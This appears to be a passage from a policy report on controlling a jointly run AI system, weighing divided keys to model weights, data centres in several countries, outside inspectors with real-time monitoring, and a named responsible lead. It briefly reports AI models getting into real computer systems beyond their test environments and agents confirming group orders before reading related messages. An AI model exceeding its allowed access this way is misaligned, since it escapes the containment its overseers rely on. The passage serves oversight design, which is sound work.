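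### Which remedies could replace NATO's safeguards?

Four proposed remedies would each do part of the work that a NATO safeguard does for soldiers.

| Remedy | NATO safeguard it would replace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divided keys to the weights | A government's consent before its forces transfer | They no longer protect weights that somebody has unlocked |
| Data centres in several countries | The power to withdraw forces | The others may have enough chips to continue |
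| Outside inspectors | The national contingent commander | They may learn of a problem too late to stop it |
| A named person responsible for each task | Unity of command | The person may lack the authority or information to act |

Forethought recommends divided keys only if they prove technically feasible. Like the codes for American nuclear bombs, the keys would give members control only until somebody used them. The project could therefore make the keys expire every few days, so that members had to renew their consent. The system would still have to prevent the host from copying the weights while the AI was running.

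**Data centres in several countries** would be the best protection against an order like the one of June 2026, especially if the keys were also divided. In Forethought's plan, the eight allies could unlock the weights without the United States and run the AI on their half of the chips. Each remedy also limits the other's risks, because a country that seizes a data centre gains little without the keys, and a group that holds the keys needs somewhere to run the model. An emergency stop would be slower, though, since the instruction has to reach every site and every host has to carry it out. Members would have to test the switches regularly, with all the hosts taking part.

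Unlike a contingent commander, an outside inspector who reads records a month later cannot stop an order in time. Inspectors would come closer to replacing the commander if they could watch the AI's tasks as they happened and order a pause. Such monitoring takes a lot of computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing OpenAI needs for it at 20% during development.

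Outsiders can also cause accidents. Besides the British test in which Mythos 5 had internet access, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems after a mistake in setting up another organisation's test environment. Inspectors of a joint AI would need containment as strict as the project's own. They would still be worth having. AISI detected and published the behaviour of Mythos 5, and a government that relied on the host to report it might never have found out.

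The experiments on AI teams support putting one person in charge, although the team leads in them were AI agents and a government would want a human who could answer for the result. Naming that person would also make it easier to show afterwards who had controlled a particular act.

Naming a lead agent is not enough. When Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had failed, Opus 5 honoured the request in 47% of runs if only a lead agent could confirm the order, and in 46% if the group simply tried again. The problem was that agents often confirmed an order before they had seen a message about it. A rule that blocked confirmation until the agent had read all its messages raised the figure to 73%. For the hospital clean-up, the director could put an Estonian official in charge and let her stop any copy on the hospitals' networks. She would also need to see Germany's and Canada's limits,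 and any unanswered objections, before she approved the work.
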